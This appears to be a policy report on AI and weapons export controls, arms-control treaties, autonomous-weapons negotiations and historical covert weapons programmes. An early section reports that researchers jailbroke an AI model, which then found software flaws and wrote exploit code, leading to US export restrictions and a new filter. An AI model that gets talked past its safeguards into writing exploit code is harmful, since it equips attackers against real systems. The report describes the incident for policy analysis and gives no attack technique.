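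At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

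Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards (jailbreaking). The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, described the flaws as minor and already known. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

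The government gave a different account. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that administration officials also claimed Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign off on it.

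Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second was a catch-all rule on military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. But the law firm found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

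A more basic question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Users of Fable 5 get answers to their requests but never receive the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the agency control such access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might point to *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. The objection that nothing was exported looks strong. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada raised it in a lawsuit on 23 June, and Commerce dropped the order a week later.

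The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

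The White House finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. It covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it did not clearly define either term (*Scoop*, 2026). The government had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Kessler had partly supported that description in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route.

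The November chip rule did not settle whether remote access to a model is an export, because BIS attached its licence requirement to the chips, which are plainly goods. BIS also deleted entry 4E091, so the Commerce list no longer has a specific entry for model weights. To restrict another closed model quickly, officials may again have to send a letter to one company.

### Does computing power measure the right thing?

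TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, not whether anyone will use it in a weapon. A processor that lets a small drone recognise a vehicle can fall far below the limit, while a data centre full of powerful chips may only recommend films. BIS conceded part of this in November by exempting computing used only for commercial recommendations. On this view, the controls burden ordinary business but fail to cover the processors that find targets for weapons.

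Defenders reply that governments restrict AI chips to slow a rival state's ability to train and run large models, and control armed drones and missile guidance through other entries on their control lists. CSET found that China's military seeks American-designed chips and uses models trained on American hardware, which suggests that the chips matter to at least one military. This is a reasonable case for the controls, but only against acquirers who need large-scale computing, and an armed group doesn't need that to make a drone follow a truck.

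The alternative is to base controls on what a system can do, and the June episode showed how difficult that is. Officials acted on a demonstration of hacking ability, and within hours they and Anthropic disagreed about whether the ability was dangerous, or even unusual. Computing power is a crude measure, but an exporter can calculate TPP from a specification sheet before a sale, and a licensing officer can apply it. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a model would help an attacker, though Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

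### Open models and commercial data

Someone who downloads an open model does not sign an end-user certificate, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Critics argue that this lets military capability spread without any government noticing. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls still impose real costs and delays in areas such as chip-making equipment, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when developers around the world publish, adapt and share models.

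Closed models can leak knowledge too. According to another Just Security article, a foreign adversary who asks a public model technical questions leaves little evidence for outsiders to find, unlike one who orders parts or meets an engineer. The company running the model may still have a record. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Someone who downloads a model and runs it themselves may have the only records.

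Commercial data raises a similar problem. In April 2025 the State Department accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of supplying images that helped the Houthis in Yemen attack American warships. The company denied it. If the accusation is right, an armed group obtained a capability close to that of a reconnaissance satellite from a commercial supplier, without anyone applying for an American export licence.

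Governments still have some control. Satellite companies need licences from their home governments, and in March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying. Large open models need powerful chips to run well, so chip controls still limit how many copies a restricted buyer can operate. Models and images are only part of a military capability. The Houthis also needed missiles and drones, which are much harder to send unnoticed than a file.

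Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the reasons for government review of closed models also apply to open ones. Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, and nobody can recall the model once it is published. The ease of removing safeguards is the usual objection to reviewing open models, but it seems a better reason to test a model before publication than to skip the test. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that administration officials told AI companies in August that they were considering extending the review to open models.

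Even so, an American review would not reach the leading Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The critics are therefore largely right about software, but export controls are likely to work better on the equipment an acquirer needs alongside it.

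### Makers who never export

Every rule in this section depends on a transfer, whether of goods, files or knowledge shared with a foreign colleague. If a workshop buys ordinary motors and cameras from shops in its own country, uses published software and keeps the finished drones, it makes no transfer that needs a licence. Neither does a state that builds a weapon from its own materials with its own engineers. Catch-all controls do not close this gap, because they too apply only when someone exports, re-exports or passes on a covered item.

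Most weapons makers need something from abroad. A country may lack a factory for advanced chips, or a workshop may need an engine that only foreign companies make, and a foreign licensing officer may then be able to refuse the export. If a maker can get everything at home, any legal obstacle must come from other laws, such as those on explosives, firearms and aviation, or from a treaty that forbids making the weapon.

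## Do arms-control treaties forbid buying, making or both?

A state that builds a weapon entirely from its own parts escapes export controls, but it may still break a treaty. That depends largely on whether its government has agreed not to make such weapons or only to limit their trade. Most states have promised never to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, whether openly or in secret. The main global treaty on tanks, missiles and other conventional weapons covers only their movement between countries. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade.

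### What four treaties forbid

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has separate rules for two groups of states. Article I binds the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article II binds all other members. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) and the Arms Trade Treaty (2013) do not divide their members in this way.

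| Treaty | Develop | Make | Acquire | Transfer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article I (five nuclear powers) | Not covered | Own production not covered; may not help other states "manufacture" | Not covered | Banned: "not to transfer" | Not covered |
| NPT, Article II (all other members) | Not named | Banned: "manufacture" | Banned: "otherwise acquire" | May not "receive the transfer" | Not named |
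| Biological Weapons Convention | Banned: "develop" | Banned: "produce" | Banned: "otherwise acquire" | Banned: "not to transfer" | Not named in the main ban |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Banned: "develop" | Banned: "produce" | Banned: "otherwise acquire" | Banned: "transfer" | Banned: "use" |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Not covered | Not covered | Only imports, as a form of transfer | Regulated, and banned in some cases | Not covered, but expected use can rule out an export |

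Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the five recognized nuclear powers free to make more nuclear weapons, although Article VI obliges them to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Article II bans the treaty's other members from both buying and making nuclear weapons, and its words "otherwise acquire" are broad enough to include theft or capture. The Biological Weapons Convention does not explicitly ban use, but this gap matters less than it seems, because the convention bans possession and the 1925 Geneva Protocol already bans using biological weapons in war.

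These bans apply whether or not the work is secret. A state that hides a chemical weapons plant violates both the ban on production and its duty to declare the plant. Inspectors check compliance with the nuclear and chemical treaties, but the biological convention has no inspectors.

The treaties bind only the governments that join them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Armed groups and companies cannot join, so the biological and chemical weapons conventions require members to outlaw at home the activities the conventions prohibit. Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires all states to have laws that prohibit armed groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

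### When a chemical is a weapon

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics, and it is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine cylinders used this way are chemical weapons under the convention, but identical cylinders used to treat water are not.

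The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a *general purpose criterion*. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, medicine or research into protective equipment. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose, so inspectors can check what a government holds as well as what it says it intends. For example, a laboratory that claims to be testing gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it could not justify holding several tonnes.

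A definition based on purpose also covers chemicals unknown to the negotiators. The Novichok nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not yet on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but it was still a chemical weapon under the treaty. A new poison designed by software would also count if someone made it for use as a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test for germs and toxins. Both tests are hard to apply before anyone uses the weapon because purpose is hard to prove, especially when the maker has a plausible civilian business.

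### When preparation becomes manufacture

The NPT does not mention developing a nuclear weapon or define "manufacture". A bomb programme can spend years on calculations, uranium enrichment and experiments before anyone assembles a device. The ban would apply very late if only final assembly counted as manufacture, but counting every useful step would make much civilian nuclear work illegal.

William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested a middle course to the Senate in 1968. He said that evidence that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype or making parts usable only in a nuclear explosive would count as manufacture. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not, if it was under *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections that check that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

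The Foster criteria are an American interpretation, and the treaty's members have never formally adopted them. Whether Iran violated Article II can depend on whether one accepts them. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003 and had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers as late as 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some technical skills. The United States had already accused Iran in 2005 of violating Article II, which is a reasonable conclusion if a violation depends on the purpose of the work. Some international lawyers read the article more narrowly and hold that a state that has only done calculations and experiments has not manufactured anything.

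This disagreement matters more as design work moves onto computers, because more of a weapons programme can then take place before anyone makes a part. The biological and chemical conventions largely avoid the problem by banning development, though they still have to allow work on vaccines and protective equipment.

### The Arms Trade Treaty stops at the border

The Arms Trade Treaty covers "export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering" of eight kinds of conventional weapon, from warships to rifles. A member must refuse a transfer if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, an exporting government must assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse if the risk is overriding. It must also take steps to prevent diversion.

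A government that makes missiles for its own army does not have to make these assessments. The treaty's preamble affirms each state's right to regulate arms "exclusively within its territory". A government can also send its own weapons abroad without applying the treaty, as long as it keeps ownership of them. The rules on parts apply only when the export would let someone assemble a listed weapon, so ordinary motors for a camera drone are normally not covered.

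Several large exporters are not members either. Russia never signed the treaty. The United States signed it but did not ratify it, and told the United Nations in 2019 that it did not intend to. American law therefore governs the American sales described earlier. China joined in 2020.

A treaty can ban making conventional weapons as well as buying them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, and a 2008 convention does the same for cluster munitions. Governments could agree to an equally broad ban on some autonomous weapons.

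### What the experts cut from the autonomous weapons text

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs, and mostly regulate how armies use them. A 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people, but not their production.

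From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all members, drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its December working draft, went further than the laser protocol. Under the draft, states were to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, although they could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

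The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed that paragraph on 3 September 2026, the day before the talks were due to end. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. He suggested that the subject could return in later negotiations.

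Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. In the afternoon session, according to another United Nations transcript, Cuba said that most delegations in the room had supported the paragraph, and New Zealand thought its substance could still be saved. Germany accepted the draft but said for the record that manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer remained "an integral part of the future negotiations". Armenia and India wanted the text to deal with the risk of diversion. Even Russia, which opposes new binding rules, proposed a reminder to consider whether terrorist groups might acquire the weapons. The chair set that proposal aside for further discussion.

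The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A few days later, In den Bosch summarised the result at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a definition, prohibitions and rules under the laws of war, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention manufacture or transfer, and Austria complained at the same meeting about "important paragraphs deleted", so the cut appears to have stood.

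The 3 September draft still used "development" and "acquisition" in a paragraph on legal reviews, which repeated the Article 36 duty to check whether new weapons are lawful. Türkiye objected to the wording because it has not joined the protocol that contains Article 36, and the United States wanted to remove "must".

The lost paragraph would probably have stopped few weapons. It applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and the maker of an autonomous missile can usually point to some lawful use, such as attacking a warship far from any civilian vessel. But it would have established that the rules cover making weapons as well as using them, and later negotiators could have widened it.

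### Capability instead of purpose

The experts defined an autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on 4 September that they had considered definitions based on a system's intended purpose or main function but had not adopted them. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach, but defining autonomous weapons by capability makes sense because an inspector would not have to prove what anyone intended to do with them. A drone with a fully autonomous mode would count even if the army that bought it promised to keep an operator in charge.

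The definition also depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. If an officer sets a weapon to look for tanks and it selects which ones to attack, the definition covers it. A weapon that attacks only a particular group of tanks the officer has identified seems to fall outside the definition.

Before the last round of talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a stronger rule that would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or target them. Like the UN human rights office, the ICRC warned that armed groups might acquire such weapons. It also wanted to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The use of other objects can change. For example, a bus that carried soldiers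 in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Even without these additions, the ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What states agreed in November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. The experts had recommended that it endorse their text and decide by consensus what their group should do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went further and proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and under the consensus rule one objection would have been enough to block it.

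As part of the compromise, the conference chose the verb "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The conference president, Julien Thöni, and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke in English of "elaborating" an instrument.

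The expert group's new mandate covers 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, the group will continue to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them, together with other possible measures. In 2028 the group should recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The mandate therefore does not rule out provisions on manufacture or transfer, but its emphasis on the laws of war favours rules about use.

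The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, because the experts now have to draft the instrument itself. Previously, they had to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, though the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

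Support was wider in New York, where 163 states in October backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The figure is not directly comparable with the roughly 100 states in Geneva, because the General Assembly has 193 members and a state can vote for such a resolution without accepting a deadline or a binding treaty.

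### Is the existing law enough?

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that the laws of war already apply fully to autonomous weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. It said the weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians, and that each state should decide how its people control them. Türkiye said the expert group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, restrict legitimate research and manufacturing, or oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

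Austria replied that without common rules every country would interpret the law in its own way. It doubted that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle the remaining disputes. The ICRC objects on more practical grounds. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

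Russia may be right about some weapons and the ICRC about others. A system that shoots down missiles over open water is much easier to use lawfully than one that targets people in a town. Many states want a treaty that reflects this difference by banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

The argument that existing law is enough is weakest on making and selling weapons. The laws of war mainly govern how armies use weapons. They require many states to review new weapons but contain no general ban on building autonomous ones, and the Arms Trade Treaty covers an autonomous weapon only if it belongs to a listed category and crosses a border. The convention's history also counts against Russia's position, because governments have repeatedly added specific rules to the general law. In September the American delegation, while objecting to the wording of another paragraph, pointed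 out that the existing protocols set special rules for mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons.

### Negotiating without consensus

In March, well before the review conference, Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin wrote that In den Bosch saw a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere. Campaigners are more enthusiastic about such a treaty. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots blamed years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The three groups had asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

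States have gone around the consensus rule before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it less than a week later by 154 votes to 3. Governments dissatisfied with the weak mine rules agreed under the 1980 convention negotiated a full ban, the Mine Ban Treaty, among themselves.

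States refused a mandate may also be able to act within the convention. In a briefing that August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that they could make a formal proposal under Article 8, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. But that conference would probably also need consensus to adopt anything, so an opponent could block the protocol there.

A treaty can have some effect even without the main military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, yet the number of countries producing anti-personnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. But several European members recently withdrew because they feared Russia, which had never given up its own mines. Governments may find autonomous weapons even harder to renounce, because both sides in Ukraine depend on drones and jamming gives them a strong reason to make the drones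 more autonomous.

Negotiators working outside the consensus rule could restore the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, and perhaps add the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Their treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel probably would not join.

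## How have states and armed groups made weapons in secret, and how were they found out?

Iraq promised not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, but in the 1980s it tried to build one. International inspectors visited its main nuclear centre regularly and found nothing wrong, because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. Other governments learned how far the work had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

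Iraq's programme is one of the best-documented cases of making weapons in secret. Libya, a Japanese cult and two armed groups in the Middle East have also tried, with very different results.

### Iraq's bomb programme

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists then turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Their main method used large electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and later published much of the research, so Iraq could build many of the machines at home. A second team worked on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, and relied more on foreign help. German engineers sold it drawings and came to Iraq to advise it.

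Iraq bought much of its other equipment openly. From 1985 to 1990 the US Commerce Department approved 771 licences to export goods worth about $1.5 billion to Iraq. Most of the goods also had civilian uses. British and German firms sold Iraq machine tools. Some officials had doubts about these sales, but for most of the decade Iraq was at war with Iran, and Western governments did not want Iran to win.

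By January 1991 Iraq had made less than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer blames poor management and political interference for the slow progress more than a shortage of money.

American intelligence knew of parts of the programme but badly underestimated its size. During the war, American aircraft bombed the main enrichment plant without knowing its purpose. One early clue was traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of Western hostages whom Iraq had held at a nuclear site. Then an Iraqi defector described the electromagnetic work. In June 1991 UN inspectors photographed lorries carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. In September the inspectors found the programme's papers in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park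 for four days, trying to get the papers back. Iraq handed over many more documents in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

### Libya and the A. Q. Khan network

Unlike Iraq, Libya tried to buy nuclear weapons technology instead of developing its own. Its supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge drawings back to Pakistan, along with a good knowledge of which European firms made the parts, and Pakistan's bomb programme used both. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

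His network worked much like an ordinary contractor. Middlemen in Dubai placed orders with workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia whose owners said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It later ordered 10,000 of a better model and obtained warhead design documents. American officials estimated that Libya paid up to $100 million.

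Libya got very little for the money. International inspectors found that its engineers had tested a few machines, but much of the equipment was still in crates. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Libyan state lacked the trained people and working institutions to use what it had bought.

British and American intelligence had followed the network for several years, according to Britain's official Butler review of 2004. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in the network, has said that he helped the CIA. In October 2003 the two governments arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to divert to Italy, where officers removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya was already negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States, and it gave up its programme that December. The officers had missed another container of parts on the ship. It reached Tripoli in March 2004, and the Libyans reported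 it themselves.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a cult with about 10,000 followers in Japan, some of them trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. From 1990 the cult worked on germ weapons and poison gas, buying chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled. Japan had no specific law against making sarin, a nerve gas, until April 1995.

The germ programme failed. Cult members released what they hoped were deadly bacteria and toxins in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The chemical work got further. In June 1994 cult members killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, but the large plant they were building never reached full production.

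The authorities detected the cult's sarin months before its attack on the Tokyo subway but did not act in time. In July 1994 neighbours of the cult's compound complained of foul smells. Police later found chemical traces of sarin in the soil nearby, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police still moved slowly, partly because they were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. In March the cult's leaders learned that a raid was coming. On the 20th they had members release hastily made, impure sarin on the subway, which killed 14 people and injured thousands.

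### The Islamic State's drones

In October 2016 two Kurdish soldiers in Iraq were examining a drone when a bomb hidden inside it exploded and killed them. Three months later the Islamic State, which then ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria, published a video of its drones dropping bombs on tanks, other vehicles and people. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that by spring 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. General Raymond Thomas, who headed American special operations, recalled a day when 70 drones flew and his side could respond only with small arms.

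The group did this by adding cheap parts to commercial quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that hobbyists fly, so that the drones could drop small munitions. Rassler traces purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers used firms they had set up in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh to send the group money, drones and other dual-use goods. A centralised bureaucracy then organised the manufacturing. The group had probably begun planning the bombing campaign at least a year before it started, though the start seemed sudden.

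Much of this became known only after the attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal documents on the drone programme that a researcher obtained after they turned up in Mosul. Investigators traced nine recovered quadcopters to sellers the brothers had not used, so there were probably other supply networks. Speckhard and Shajkovci report that Danish police arrested two people in September 2018 on suspicion of buying drones for the group, and that the pair were believed to belong to a much larger network.

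By then the Islamic State had lost most of its territory. Observers reported only seven of its drones in September 2017. The armies that took its cities and workshops probably did more to end the bombing than any restriction on drone sales.

### The Houthis' arms industry

The Houthis are a Yemeni armed movement that seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014. They govern much of the country's northwest, and in September 2026 they advanced rapidly and took control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the mouth of the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen’s Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026). When they took Sana'a, their most advanced weapons were anti-tank missiles, but they have since fired missiles and drones at Israel, Saudi Arabia and American warships.

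The Houthis first used long-range missiles captured from the Yemeni army, but these had probably run out by mid-2017. Iran then supplied complete weapons, despite a UN arms embargo on the group since 2015. From about 2018, the Houthis began assembling and making more of their own weapons. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* tracks this change in a database of almost 140 seizures of Houthi-bound shipments. By 2020, about 35% of recorded seizures were of components and raw materials. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the items seized were for making weapons. Of the items documented from 2021 to 2025, 35% originated in China and 21% in Iran.

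These figures cover only what officers caught, and they count items regardless of importance, so a crate of electric motors and a missile guidance unit may each be one item. Gornall (2026), in *The supply chains and gaps in export controls that make it easier*, reports that only about 5% of the parts documented from one seizure were made in Iran, but a missile built largely from parts made elsewhere can still depend on Iranian designers. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, based on more than 800 parts seized in 2024 and 2025, finds that Iranian supplies were continuing.

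The Houthis received training in how to use and make these weapons, as well as parts for them. Their members trained in Iran and Lebanon, and in Syria until Bashar al-Assad fell, while advisers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Lebanese group Hezbollah travelled to Yemen. The Century Foundation's researchers found that every major Houthi missile and aerial drone had an Iranian counterpart. The group could make missile bodies, fuel and explosives, but relied on Iran for designs, guidance systems and some critical parts, including fins and motors.

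Part of that dependence may now be easing. The National's *Houthis make 'major leap' building advanced missiles with greater Middle East range* (2026) reports that investigators found custom-made fins, airframe parts and rocket motor components for a Kheibar Shekan, an Iranian ballistic missile, in four containers that arrived in Aden from China in 2025. A Chinese maker of precision metal parts had produced them, and the Houthis appeared to have bought them without going through Iran's networks. The investigators concluded that the group had gone beyond reassembling Iranian missiles. But Nawaf Obaid of King's College London told the newspaper that the Houthis had "not yet mastered" the technology and could not build missiles in large numbers. China has said it observes the UN embargo.

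UN investigators broadly agree that the Houthis' local arms production is growing, but they have struggled to examine it. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) had no detailed section on weapons because the UN had not yet appointed the panel's arms expert. The Houthis did not let the panel into their territory, and 63% of its letters to governments, companies and other bodies had gone unanswered by mid-August. According to an Arabic-language account by i24NEWS, *شبكات إمداد معقدة وتقنيات تجارية.. كيف يوسّع الحوثيون قدراتهم العسكرية؟*, the panel's 2026 report describes marked growth in Houthi arms production since 2018 and 2019, using industrial chemicals and imported parts from civilian markets. The panel cautions that trade figures can indicate a risk but cannot prove who used the goods or for what.

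The Houthis are less secretive than Iraq was. They hide where their factories are and how parts reach them, but they publicise their arms production. In 2018 their media showed workers making drone moulds, mortar shells and mines, and in October 2025 their leader claimed that Yemen was first among Arab states in arms production, though they have reason to exaggerate.

### What the makers bought and what they could not

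| Case | Bought | Made | People, money and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, to 1991 | Machine tools, electronics, centrifuge drawings and advice | Electromagnetic enrichment machines | Thousands of people and up to $10 billion, by inspectors' early estimates, over about nine years | Less than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium |
| Libya, to 2003 | Centrifuges, parts and a warhead design | Almost nothing | Up to $100 million, over about eight years | A few machines tested |
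| Aum Shinrikyo, to 1995 | Chemicals and laboratory equipment | Sarin | A few trained scientists and their helpers; about $30 million on the sarin plant, by a common estimate; about five years | Two deadly gas attacks, no working germ weapon |
| Islamic State, to 2017 | Commercial drones and parts | Modified drones and small munitions | Total cost and staff unknown; at least a year of planning | Up to 100 or more drone bombings a month |
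| Houthis, since about 2018 | Engines, electronics, metal parts, chemicals and factory machines | Drones, mines and parts of missiles | Total cost and staff unknown; foreign instructors | Attacks as far away as Israel |

All five bought important parts or materials, and all except Libya also did substantial work of their own. The purchases gave outsiders a chance to notice what they were doing, although sellers and licensing officials often let the sales go ahead.

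A shortage of skill also held back several of the makers. Some of this skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the ability could partly disappear if experienced designers retired without passing it on. Iraq had access to published American research on electromagnetic enrichment but still had trouble getting its machines to work well. Libya had drawings and finished parts but few engineers who could use them.

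Aum's record supports this. Richard Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed convicted members for the study *Aum Shinrikyo* and found that producing and spreading biological weapons took more hands-on skill than doing the same with chemical weapons. The cult also had trouble making ordinary weapons, reportedly finishing only one of a planned 1,000 copies of a Russian assault rifle.

Poor management and lack of time, as well as lack of skill, help explain these failures. Asahara's followers were afraid to bring him bad news, Iraq's managers answered to a dictator, and bombing interrupted Iraq's work. A programme with better management or more time might have learned what it needed. The Houthis have had about eight years to learn, with experienced foreigners to teach them.

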